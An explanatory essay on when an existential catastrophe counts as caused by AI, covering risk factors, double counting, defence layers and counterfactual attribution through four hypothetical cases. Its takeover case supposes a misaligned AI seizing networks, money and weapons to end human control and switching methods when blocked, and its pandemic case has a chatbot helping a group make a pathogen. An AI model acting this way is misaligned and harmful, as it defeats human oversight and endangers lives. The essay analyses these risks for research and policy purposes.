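# When a catastrophe counts as caused by AI: direct risks, contributing factors and double counting

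## The question: one catastrophe, several causes

Researchers who study the worst outcomes of artificial intelligence often ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or some other disaster that humanity never recovers from. The question is simplest when an AI system does all the damage. But in many scenarios, people, weapons, diseases and failing institutions do most of the damage, and AI makes one step easier or more likely. Whether such an event counts as caused by AI affects how large the risk from AI appears, which work seems worth funding, and who should answer for the harm. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have long argued about outcomes with several causes, and much of what they worked out applies to AI.

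### Four cases

In the war case, two nuclear-armed states are in a standoff. One of them relies on an AI tool that combines satellite images, radio traffic and troop movements to warn of an attack. The tool misreads a military exercise as preparation for a launch. The country's leaders, with minutes to decide, believe the warning and order a nuclear strike. The other state retaliates. Smoke from burning cities dims the sun for years, harvests fail, and the survivors never rebuild.

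In the pandemic case, a small group wants to kill as many people as it can but lacks the training. Its members ask a chatbot for help whenever they get stuck. With that help they make a pathogen and release it, and the disease spreads faster than governments can respond. Too few people survive to rebuild anything like the old civilization.

The institutions case takes about twenty years. Courts, newsrooms and emergency services hand more and more of their work to AI systems. Experienced staff leave and nobody replaces them, and the public stops believing court rulings and the news. Then comes a run of bad harvests like those earlier governments had handled. This time food distribution breaks down, then public order, and the collapse is permanent.

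In the takeover case, included for contrast, a misaligned AI system gains control of computer networks, money and weapons and uses them to end human control over the future, without any human deciding to help it. A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

These routes all have counterparts in the literature. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone, describes three ways AI might lead to global catastrophe. It might make warfare more destructive or help a conflict escalate. It might advance fields such as bioscience faster than people can understand and govern them. Or humans might lose control of a very capable system, the route that scholars discuss most and link most directly to extinction. The institutions case is closer to a process described in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki,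 2026), where people delegate so much to AI that they gradually lose meaningful influence. That process needs no sudden disaster, but the institutions case ends in one, which makes the causes harder to separate.

### Existential catastrophe and hazard

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a permanent collapse or loss of control. The core of this definition comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers Ord's definition essentially equivalent to an earlier one by Nick Bostrom. People can survive an existential catastrophe. Greaves's examples include a war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world.

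A hazard is a source of harm, such as nuclear weapons, an engineered pathogen or a misaligned AI system. AI is the hazard in the takeover case, but the weapons are the hazard in the war case, because the warning tool harms nobody by itself. The institutions case is less clear. Bad harvests set off the collapse, but AI had weakened the services that would have contained it. AI therefore looks like an existential risk factor in that case, which is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe, usually by making some hazard more likely or more deadly.

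All four stories assume that humanity never recovers, which is the hardest step. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh also collects expert judgments of the risk from engineered pathogens, which range from "extremely low" to Ord's 1 in 30 for the coming century. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that an argument for an existential outcome must show separately how the first failure spreads, why attempts to stop it fail, and why people cannot recover.

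This matters for attribution as well as for probability, because anything that blocks recovery is also a cause. The extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs is an example. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the asteroid struck an environment that huge volcanic eruptions had already put under stress. People usually blame the asteroid alone, but the eruptions may have determined how many species survived.

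### Asking beforehand and asking afterwards

People often confuse two questions about such cases. The first is how much AI raises the chance of catastrophe. People ask this beforehand, usually about a type of event, such as whether AI warning tools make nuclear war more likely. The second is whether AI caused a particular catastrophe, which comes up only after it has happened.

Statisticians call the first a question about the effects of causes and the second a question about the causes of effects. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, explain the difference with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court found that they had not shown that Lipitor can cause diabetes at the three lower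 doses, and left the question open for the highest dose. It also found that the women in the two test cases could not show that the drug had caused their diabetes.

Dawid and Musio distinguish four questions that one might ask about a single patient. The war case has a version of each.

| Question | About a patient | About the war case |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | She has started taking the drug. Will she develop diabetes? | A state has installed an AI warning tool. Will there be a nuclear war? |
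| Backcasting | She has diabetes. Did she take the drug? | There has been a nuclear war. Did either side use such a tool? |
| Decision | Should she take the drug? | Should the state install the tool? |
| Attribution | She took the drug and developed diabetes. Did the drug cause it? | The state installed the tool and war followed. Did the tool cause it? |

Forecasting and backcasting need only statistics, while decision and attribution are causal questions. Forecasting, backcasting and decision each concern an event that nobody has observed yet, and good enough data would give its probability. In attribution, both events are known, and the doubt is about whether one caused the other. The answer depends on what would have happened without the first event. Dawid and Musio show that data from other cases can narrow the range of answers but in general cannot reduce it to one. *From Statistical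 Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) traces this difficulty to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that the effects of causes are much easier to study than the causes of effects.

In the war case, then, investigators could have excellent evidence that AI tools produce false alarms and still not know whether these leaders would have fired anyway. Or the records might prove that these leaders would not have fired without the tool's warning, even if such tools prevent more wars than they cause.

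The two questions differ in whether they look forward or back, and only loosely in whether they concern general or particular cases. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) points out that a forward-looking question can concern a single individual, as when a doctor predicts how one patient will respond to a treatment. A defence ministry can likewise ask whether its own tool raises the chance of war this year.

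Some invented numbers show how far the answers can diverge. Suppose that in a world without AI the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10%. Suppose that AI halves this to 5%, through better vaccines and better diplomacy, but also adds a separate 3% chance of a catastrophe that everyone would agree AI had caused. The total is then 8%. Write *C* for an existential catastrophe:

- the effect of AI on the risk is P(*C* with AI) − P(*C* without AI) = 8% − 10% = −2 percentage points;
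- the chance of a catastrophe that AI causes is 3%.

AI makes this world safer on balance, even though there is a 3% chance that AI destroys it. Someone who hears only the 3% figure could easily mistake it for the amount by which removing AI would reduce the total risk.

Most published forecasts are of the second kind. They predict a verdict, so they depend on the forecaster's rule for reaching it. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked some participants for the probability of "future AI advances causing" human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It asked others about human inability to control advanced AI systems causing the same outcome. The takeover case fits both versions. The war case could fit the first, but it is hard to see as a failure to control an advanced system, because the tool had no aims of its own and people gave the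 order. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance above 10%, but these percentages don't show how many had wars or pandemics in mind.

Forecasting projects have worded the question differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and separately about one on that scale "directly caused by AI". On the public forecasting site Metaculus, a question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. The 468 forecasters put the chance at 25%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) has the most explicit definition, which counts extinction as due to AI if AI is the direct or proximate cause. This includes events that would have been extremely unlikely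 without AI's substantial involvement within the year before.

The backward question is harder to ask about an existential catastrophe than about Lipitor. After extinction, nobody is left to ask it. If people survive, they may not know that the catastrophe was existential, because that depends on whether humanity ever recovers. Greaves makes this point about an AI-assisted dictatorship that seems certain to last. An observer soon after the takeover could not rule out that it would fall. So in practice, people ask the backward question about smaller disasters that have happened and existential ones that they only imagine.

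### What an answer is for

People want an attribution for at least three purposes: to add up risk estimates, to choose what to work on, and to assign responsibility. Sometimes one study serves all of them. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a survey in which 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause catastrophe, as a guide to priorities, and also said who should be responsible for dealing with them. (Catastrophe in that study can mean a million deaths, far short of an existential one.)

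Estimates can be added only if their categories don't overlap. If one estimate covers nuclear war and another covers AI, a nuclear war caused by AI has to go under one heading, or be split between them in shares that sum to one. Otherwise the total counts the same war twice, which is known as double counting. The experts' answers were clearly not designed to be added. MIT Sloan reports that they judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe if nothing changes, and those chances sum to more than 180%. Overlap is only one possible reason the total exceeds 100%. A comment under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post about the Metaculus questions, notes that a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and a bioengineered one in 2060 could both happen. That explanation doesn't apply to extinction, which can happen only once.

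Someone choosing what to work on needs to know what would change if they acted, and for that purpose overlap between causes does no harm. A better warning tool might have prevented the war, and so might a rule giving leaders more time to decide. Advocates of each can truthfully say that their proposal would have prevented the war, although both are describing the same prevented war. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Bob, who wants to know why another house burned down so that he can protect his own. He needs to know what sets houses on fire, and he has to assume that his house works like the one that burned. A funder studying past AI failures is in much the same position, but has less reason to make that assumption because next year's systems may fail in other ways.

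People are usually held responsible for things that have already happened. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) observes that most scientific research examines what effects a cause has, while in law the main question is what caused an effect that has already occurred. But a causal link alone is not enough for blame. Greaves imagines that helping someone across a road leads, through an unforeseeable chain of events, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. The helper caused the dictatorship, but hardly anyone would blame them for it. Responsibility can also mean a duty to prevent a harm, and this duty can fall on people who would not be to blame for the harm. The experts in Noetel's study assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. One could agree with them and still think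 that, in the pandemic case, the group that released the pathogen is to blame.

One definition of "caused by AI" therefore doesn't have to serve all three purposes, and a rule that works well for one can mislead when used for another. The one-year limit that McCaslin and colleagues use is reasonable in a forecasting question, which needs a rule that different judges would apply in the same way. It works badly in the institutions case, because AI systems would still be running in the final year but most of the damage would be much older, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether the involvement fell inside the limit. A funder who chose projects by the same rule would have little reason to consider harm that takes twenty years to build up.

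## Direct risks and existential risk factors

Toby Ord drew the distinction between direct risks and existential risk factors in his book *The Precipice* (2020). An asteroid poses a direct risk, because the impact itself could destroy humanity's long-term potential. A war between great powers probably would not do that, but it could make other disasters more likely, so Ord calls it an existential risk factor. The EA Forum's online encyclopedia entry *Existential risk factor* defines the opposite, an existential security factor, as a factor that makes existential catastrophe less probable. Ord thinks better education might be one.

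### Measuring a factor

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, interviewed Ord about how to measure a risk factor. He imagined pressing a button that guaranteed a century without great-power war, and asked how much the total existential risk would fall. His guess was about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. In symbols, with *C* for an existential catastrophe and *F* for the factor:

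effect of *F* = P(*C* with *F* as it is now) − P(*C* with *F* removed)

Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, or 16.7%. On his figures, removing great-power war would cut this by a tenth, to 15%, so such war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points, or 1 in 60. He estimates the risk from all natural hazards together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at roughly 1 in 10,000. Yet he says that people who worry about existential risk readily see someone who works on asteroids as a colleague but tend to overlook someone who works on relations between China and America.

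For a security factor the comparison runs the other way, between the present and a world with more of the factor.

The result depends both on how likely the factor is and on how much difference it makes if it occurs. Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 1 in 5, which is an invented figure. Ord's numbers then fit together only if existential risk is about 23.3% in a century with such a war and 15% in a century without one:

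1/5 × (23.3% − 15%) = 1.7 percentage points

War contributes more to existential risk if it becomes more likely, even if it would be no more destructive than before. War may already have become more likely. Ord wrote in 2024 that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war, and that the situation was markedly worse than anyone had expected when he was writing his book.

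The same arithmetic explains why Ord doubts many stories in which one disaster follows another. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both happen only 1 time in 10,000. Even a large interaction between disasters may add little risk. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000. If extreme climate change had a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would multiply that risk by ten, the interaction would add less than 0.005 percentage points. Ordinary climate change could matter more if it strained governments enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. Ord estimates those risks at 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, and the strain would account for about 1.2 percentage points of the combined risk, more than 250 times as much. He offers this only as a rough sketch, and his own guess for climate change as a risk factor is lower, between 0.1% and 1%.

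Like ordinary climate change, AI is already present almost everywhere, so estimates of its contribution to existential risk don't have to be multiplied by a small chance that it will be present. If AI made nuclear war or an engineered pandemic even slightly more likely, it could contribute more to existential risk than a rare and spectacular accident.

But "AI" is too broad to be a useful factor. In the earlier hypothetical example, AI as a whole would be a security factor by Ord's measure because it lowered the total risk, even though it could still cause a catastrophe. A government could act on this result only by keeping or removing all AI, and it rarely faces that choice. The measure is more informative for narrower uses, such as AI in nuclear warning systems or chatbots that answer questions about pathogens.

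Ord also calls the idea of a risk factor dangerous. Nearly everything people already care about affects existential risk somehow, so anyone can argue that their favourite cause is a risk factor and carry on as before. A very large risk factor may also be a poor thing to work on, if so many other things affect it that one more person makes almost no difference. Great-power war, for example, may account for 1.7 points of risk, but no charity can simply eliminate it.

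### What public health does with overlapping causes

Ord took the idea from his earlier work in global health. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates what people die of around the world. Its researchers assign each death to one underlying cause, such as lung cancer or heart disease, so the deaths from each cause add up to the total. They also estimate how much less death and illness there would be without each risk factor, such as smoking, alcohol or high blood pressure. These estimates overlap, because two or three risk factors may each have been necessary for the same death.

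Suppose 1,000 workers smoke and breathe in asbestos, and 50 of them die of lung cancer. If none had smoked, 5 would have died, compared with 10 if there had been no asbestos and 1 with neither exposure. Smoking then accounts for 45 deaths and asbestos for 40, which adds up to 85, although only 50 people died. Both numbers are correct, because each is the number of deaths avoided by removing one exposure while the other stays. Once the employer has removed the asbestos, persuading everyone to stop smoking saves 9 lives instead of 45.

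Ord makes the same point about his button for eliminating an existential risk factor. Once one factor has been eliminated, eliminating another will reduce the risk by less than was estimated for that factor alone. There is therefore no reason to expect the contributions of risk factors to add up to the total risk.

In this comparison, hazards correspond to diseases and existential risk factors to smoking. Some things belong in both categories. For example, the Global Burden of Disease study lists alcohol use disorders among the causes of death and alcohol use among the risk factors. This isn't confusing as long as the two lists are kept separate. AI could also appear on both lists, as a hazard in the takeover case and a risk factor in the war case.

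The evidence is far weaker than it is for smoking, though. Epidemiologists can compare millions of smokers with millions of people who never smoked, but nobody can compare planets with and without great-power war. *A critique of The Precipice*, an entry in a criticism contest, praises Ord's treatment of risk factors but complains that he gives no clear way to combine it with his other tools. In its example, one person ranks AI first because it is the most likely to cause an existential catastrophe and may give no warning. Another ranks nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave humanity vulnerable to other risks. In principle, Ord's measure can settle part of this disagreement, because it puts both the direct risk from nuclear war and its effect on other risks in percentage points, which can be compared with the figure for AI. In practice, each side could choose estimates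 that support its view. The critique also finds no evidence that forecasts work more than about five years ahead, and estimating a risk factor requires forecasts for a counterfactual world as well as the actual one.

### Three layers of defence

Ord's measure gives the size of a factor's effect without any account of how the factor works. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), supply part of that account. They describe three layers of defence, and a hazard has to get through all of them to kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually rebuild. The probability *p* that a hazard causes extinction is then

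*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, *g* is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. For existential catastrophe more broadly, *e* would also have to include a permanent collapse that leaves survivors.

A risk factor, on this account, is something that weakens one or more layers, often against many hazards at once. AI could act on all three, in either direction:

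| Layer | How AI could weaken it | How AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A false warning of attack, or laboratory advice for someone making a pathogen | Fewer false alarms, or better screening of orders for dangerous genetic material |
| Response | Automated systems that spread damage before people can step in, or false claims that turn the public against health advice | Earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine design |
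| Resilience | Farms, power grids and hospitals that nobody can run without AI | Technical knowledge that survivors can still use |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe several ways a spreading disaster can defeat the response layer. It may break down trust between those who need to cooperate, go unnoticed for too long, or move too fast for anyone to act. They expect automation to create larger systems that run without people, which gives damage more chances to spread without anyone deciding to spread it. Their example of speed is stock trading, although they note that later research traced most very brief market crashes to a single large order rather than a chain reaction among trading programs.

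Because the three probabilities multiply, small effects on several layers can produce a large effect on the total. Suppose *c* is 20%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 1%, so that *p* is 0.1%. If AI raises any one of them by half, *p* rises to 0.15%, an increase of 0.05 percentage points. If AI raises all three by half, *p* rises to about 0.34%, more than three times its original value. That is an increase of about 0.24 points, although the three separate increases add up to only 0.15. The remaining 0.09 points come from the increases multiplying one another and can't be attributed to any single layer. A researcher who studied only the effect of AI on warning systems would therefore miss most of the increase.

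The layers also show that the same hazard, in this case nuclear war, can lead to catastrophe in different ways. The war case is close to one of the paper's own examples, in which a faulty warning system leads a nuclear power to launch first, and the smoke ruins harvests until nobody is left. In another example, leaders deliberately use nuclear weapons as a conventional war gets worse. Some people survive, but civilization never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have prevented kills the survivors. Better warning tools could have stopped the false alarm in the first war but would have done little about the deliberate escalation in the second.

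A risk factor may have no obvious connection to the disaster that follows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and so many planes were diverted to Tenerife that the airport could not keep taxiing planes off the runway as it normally did. The collision was possible only because of the attack, and AI plays the same role in the institutions case.

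### Existing AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied Ord's idea to AI that already existed or that developers had a clear path to building. Much of the work on existential risk from AI had assumed a future system at least as capable as a human. Researchers who studied the harms of existing AI, such as surveillance and disinformation, rarely connected them with existential risk. To connect these two areas of research, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI could already be making other hazards worse, and that this argument needed no assumptions about the abilities of future systems.

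They considered two broad effects of AI. It changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and it changes what information people receive. From there they traced routes to particular hazards:

- An AI arms race could make nuclear war or the use of biological weapons more likely. It could also take money and attention away from other dangers.
- Social media algorithms that reward anger could divide the public until governments can no longer pass laws on urgent problems. In a pandemic, the same algorithms could spread false claims about masks and vaccines.
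- Malicious people could use AI to design pathogens.
- AI surveillance could help a repressive regime stay in power indefinitely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

Several of these harms build up slowly, a pattern that some writers call accumulative risk.

Today's AI could also be a risk factor for a catastrophe caused by later AI. Companies or states racing to develop AI may neglect safety, and if they are still doing so when they build a much more capable system, that system could be the misaligned AI of the takeover case. Separate estimates for AI as a hazard and AI as a risk factor could then count this catastrophe twice.

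In the paper's diagram of these routes, relations between states affect five of the six sources of existential risk, while surveillance affects only one, the repressive regime. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take this as a tentative reason to study relations between states first, but stress that the conclusion is highly uncertain. Counting arrows is a weak guide to priorities because the arrows don't show how much risk each route adds. One arrow represents the carbon emissions from training AI models, and the paper cites an estimate of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a single language model, equal to about 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That arrow looks the same as the one for engineered pathogens, although hardly anyone would expect the two to add similar amounts of existential risk.

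A more basic limit is that the paper deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk. It gives good reasons to think AI can raise the risk by several routes, but showing that AI is an existential risk factor on balance, by Ord's measure, would also require estimating how much AI reduces the risk. This may not matter much when judging a narrow use of AI, since someone can object to a bad warning tool without working out whether AI as a whole does more good than harm.

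### Is there really a difference?

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a short forum post, makes the case that the distinction has little behind it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Part of the argument is mathematical. If *Y* raises the probability of *X*, then *X* also raises the probability of *Y*, because both statements are equivalent to

P(*X* and *Y*) > P(*X*) × P(*Y*)

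and this formula treats *X* and *Y* exactly alike.

Raising the probability of a catastrophe is not enough to make something a risk factor for it, because if one event makes another more likely, the second also makes the first more likely. Suppose that in 1,000 possible versions of the next fifty years, some state relies on an AI warning tool in 400, nuclear war happens in 50, and both happen in 30. The chance of war is 5% overall and 7.5% where the tool is in use. The chance that the tool is in use is 40% overall and 60% where there is a war. Each makes the other 1.5 times as likely, so a test based only on probability would also count nuclear war as a risk factor for using the tool.

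The mathematics is right, so a risk factor has to do more than raise a probability in this sense. A commenter under the post compares the problem to Newton's equation for force, mass and acceleration. Pushing a sofa makes it move, but the equation doesn't show that the push causes the movement. The commenter's solution comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. On this view, a cause is something one could change in order to change something else. A government may lower the chance of war by removing the warning tool, whereas preventing the war would leave the tool in place.

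Ord's imaginary button also avoids a mistake that is hard to see in the 1,000 histories. Frightened governments may be more likely both to buy warning tools and to fight. War would then be more common among states that have the tools even if the tools had no effect, and removing them would prevent nothing. Comparing these states with states that lack the tools could therefore make the tools look like a cause of war. Pressing the button would change only the factor itself and let everything else follow, so any change in the number of wars would be an effect of the tools.

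The post also notes that many things are both direct risks and risk factors. Climate change might make the Earth unable to support complex societies, or it might only leave humanity more vulnerable to something else. Ord agrees and estimates the two separately, at about 0.1% for the direct risk and between 0.1% and 1% for the effect on other risks. This is a good reason to classify each route to catastrophe as direct or indirect, rather than putting a whole subject such as "climate change" or "AI" into one category. AI, for example, has a direct route to catastrophe in the takeover case and an indirect one through the warning tool.

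The hardest objection concerns the word "direct". Suppose a pandemic kills most people, and then a war among the survivors causes a permanent collapse. People usually think of pandemics as hazards and wars as risk factors, but here the war seems to be the direct risk, though perhaps only because it happened last.

Taking the last event as the direct cause gives strange results in other cases. In the nuclear war case, the last event is famine, since most people die when harvests fail. Yet people treat nuclear weapons as the hazard, not as a mere risk factor, because a large nuclear war could cause that famine even if nothing else had gone wrong. This suggests asking instead whether a hazard could cause the catastrophe under otherwise normal conditions. In the case of a pandemic followed by war, neither passes this test. A healthy civilization would have survived the war, and the survivors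 of the pandemic might have rebuilt in peace. Calling either one "the" direct risk hides the fact that the catastrophe required both.

But "normal conditions" is vague, and people decide what counts as normal according to what they are trying to control. In the commenter's examples, a biosecurity specialist treats great-power conflict as an outside factor, and someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan treats bioterrorism as one. Similarly, in the war case, a company deciding whether to sell the warning tool treats nuclear weapons as part of the background, while a diplomat negotiating a cut in nuclear arsenals treats the tool that way. The two could agree about every causal fact and still disagree about whether the hazard is the tool or the weapons.

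They should still agree on how much the risk would fall if the company withheld the tool, or if both states gave up their weapons, provided they make the same assumptions about everything else. For anyone deciding what to do, the size of that reduction matters much more than the label, which is mainly useful for showing which route a risk estimate covers.

### When AI needs another hazard

Even the takeover case is not purely about AI, because an AI system trying to kill people would need some means of doing it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, examines this problem. The researchers started from the hypothesis that no scenario they could describe would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, then looked for scenarios that might disprove it. They considered three means by which AI might cause extinction: nuclear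 weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, which is deliberate interference with the Earth's climate.

The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the researchers concluded extinction was not plausible by any of the three unless some actor was trying to cause it. They considered malicious geoengineering a real threat. Someone could make the Earth too hot to live on by manufacturing enormous quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. But this threat would exist even without AI, and the researchers found it unclear what AI would add. By Ord's measure, AI's contribution is only the difference it makes, so it could be close to zero even in a frightening scenario that involves AI.

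Lists of dangers often name AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately, although these categories can overlap. If an AI system killed everyone with an engineered virus, the catastrophe would fit under both AI and pandemics. A one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers signed places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist describes pandemics and nuclear war as more real and tangible concerns than AI doom, yet two of the three means of extinction in the RAND study are nuclear weapons and pathogens.

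Treating AI as always a risk factor, and weapons as the only direct risks, would miss an important difference between the war case and a capable AI system that is trying to end human control. Without nuclear weapons, the catastrophe in the war case cannot happen, but the AI system can look for another method. The RAND researchers thought a capable attacker might combine several methods. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly put deliberate attempts to reach every last person in a separate class, because the attacker can anticipate how people plan to survive and act against those plans.

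So the takeover route is arguably direct even if the AI system needs a pathogen or a missile to cause the catastrophe. The danger comes from a system that keeps pursuing its goal when one method is blocked, and removing any single weapon may reduce the risk only a little. The warning tool has no goal of its own. This is a difference of degree, since a human group with a chatbot can also switch methods, and an AI system may have only one method that works. The argument also depends on the system being both capable and determined, which is what people dispute about the takeover case.

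RAND's conclusion covers only extinction. An AI system that permanently took control of the world but left people alive would still cause an existential catastrophe, and it might not need a weapon that could kill everyone. Evidence that humans are hard to exterminate is therefore weaker evidence that they would stay in control than that they would survive.

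## The counterfactual test: would it have happened without AI?

The simplest way to decide whether AI caused a catastrophe is to ask whether it would have happened without AI. Lawyers call this the but-for test. By this test, an AI warning tool caused a war if the war would not have happened but for the tool. The test is easy to apply when AI supplies something that nothing else would have supplied. It is harder to apply when AI only raises a risk, when something else would have had the same effect, or when people disagree about what "without AI" means.

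### Lewis's account

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes his starting point: "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". For two separate events *c* and *e* that both happened, Lewis says that *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if

if *c* had not occurred, *e* would not have occurred.

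Lewis judges such a statement by imagining the worlds most like ours in which *c* doesn't occur and asking whether *e* occurs in them. In practice this usually means keeping the past as it was until just before *c*, making the smallest change that removes *c*, and letting events continue from there. In the war case, we keep the standoff, the military exercise and the missiles, along with any fear that led the state to buy the tool, as with Ord's imaginary button. We remove only the tool's warning. If the leaders then hold their fire, the war depended on the warning.

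Many things pass the but-for test. The war would also not have happened without the exercise, the missiles or the leaders' order, and Lewis counts all of these as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of flowers that die because a gardener forgets to water them. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but most people name only the gardener as the cause, because watering them was the gardener's job. Lewis would say that both failures were causes, but that the Queen's is not worth mentioning. So the test can show that AI was one cause of a catastrophe, but not that it was the main one. Courts shorten the list by also asking how close each cause was to the harm.

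Lewis later extended the theory to cases of chance, so that *c* is a cause of *e* if *e* would have been much less likely without *c*. Suppose a bomb will explode if a radiation counter clicks often enough in ten minutes, and someone turns a dial that makes this much more likely. If the bomb explodes, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. AI as a risk factor is often like the dial. In those cases, the useful question is how likely it is that AI made the difference.

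### The probability of causation

Write *p*₁ for the risk with AI and *p*₀ for the risk without it. The usual formula for the probability of causation, the chance that a catastrophe which occurred would not have occurred without AI, is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose the risk of an engineered pandemic over the next decade is 3% with AI and 2% without it. If such a pandemic happens, the formula gives a chance of (3 − 2)/3, or one third, that it would not have happened without AI. In the takeover case *p*₀ is zero, because there would be no AI system to take control, so the formula gives 100%.

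Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the formula is exact only under two assumptions. One is that AI never prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. To see why this matters, imagine 1,000 possible versions of the decade, and suppose that each one runs twice, once with AI and once without. There are 30 pandemics with AI and 20 without. These totals are compatible with very different histories:

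| Pandemics AI prevents | Pandemics that happen either way | Pandemics AI causes | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 100% |

If AI never prevents a pandemic, the answer is one third. If it may prevent some, the answer could be anywhere from one third to 100%. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow this range from the two risks alone. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had already shown in 1989 that the probability of causation depends on how causes and effects are connected in individual cases, which overall rates don't reveal.

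The formula also assumes no confounding, meaning that the cases with AI and those without it don't differ in some other way that affects the risk. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. The formula gives 2/16, or 12.5%. In a second study, 2,000 patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who did, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who didn't, 28 died.

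The experiment implies that if nobody had taken the drug, 14 in 1,000 would have died, which is 28 of the 2,000 patients in the second study. But 28 people who avoided the drug did die, so they account for all of those deaths. In this example, every patient who would have died without the drug had avoided it, so the drug must have killed both of the users who died. The probability of causation for them is 100%, not 12.5%.

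Something similar could happen with warning tools. If only stable, cautious states bought them, and such states almost never started wars by mistake, then a war that followed a false warning would very probably be due to the tool. This could be true even if a trial that randomly assigned tools to states found only a small average effect.

Civil courts often ask whether something was "more likely than not" the cause. The formula gives more than one half only when *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀, so AI would have to raise a 2% risk above 4%. Courts have often required a doubled risk for this reason, according to Tian and Pearl, who call the rule conservative because, without confounding, the formula can underestimate the probability of causation but can't overestimate it. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes that the probability can exceed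 50% even when the risk has not doubled. In the middle row of the table, for example, AI raises the risk by only half but causes two thirds of the pandemics. An increase that falls short of doubling therefore doesn't show that AI probably made no difference.

Climate scientists apply the same formula to extreme weather and call it the "fraction of attributable risk". They run climate models with and without human greenhouse gas emissions and count how often a heatwave as severe as the real one appears in each. Nobody has a comparable model of wars or pandemics. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates what the risk would be without language models from the past frequency of similar events, detailed case studies and expert judgment. This works reasonably well for common crimes such as fraud, but much less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there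 is no past rate to start from.

### Without which AI?

The formula needs a baseline, which is the world without AI, or with less AI, that people compare with the actual one. Suppose again that the actual risk of a pandemic is 3%. The table shows how much the answer can depend on the baseline, using invented figures:

| Baseline | Risk in that world | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 2.0% | 33% |
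| AI frozen at today's level | 2.5% | 17% |
| One model withheld, everything else unchanged | 2.9% | 3% |

Three people could give these three answers while agreeing on every fact. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer, think that causal claims always involve a comparison of this kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and becomes ill. Stealing the cake made her ill if the alternative was leaving without it, but not if the alternative was paying for it. Similarly, using the warning tool might have caused the war if the alternative was having no warning system, but might not have if the alternative was a team of tired human analysts.

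Each baseline has a different use. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what would happen if it withheld that model. A government considering a halt to further development needs to compare outcomes with a world where AI stays at today's level. No one can still choose a world without AI, but comparing with one shows how much risk the technology has added.

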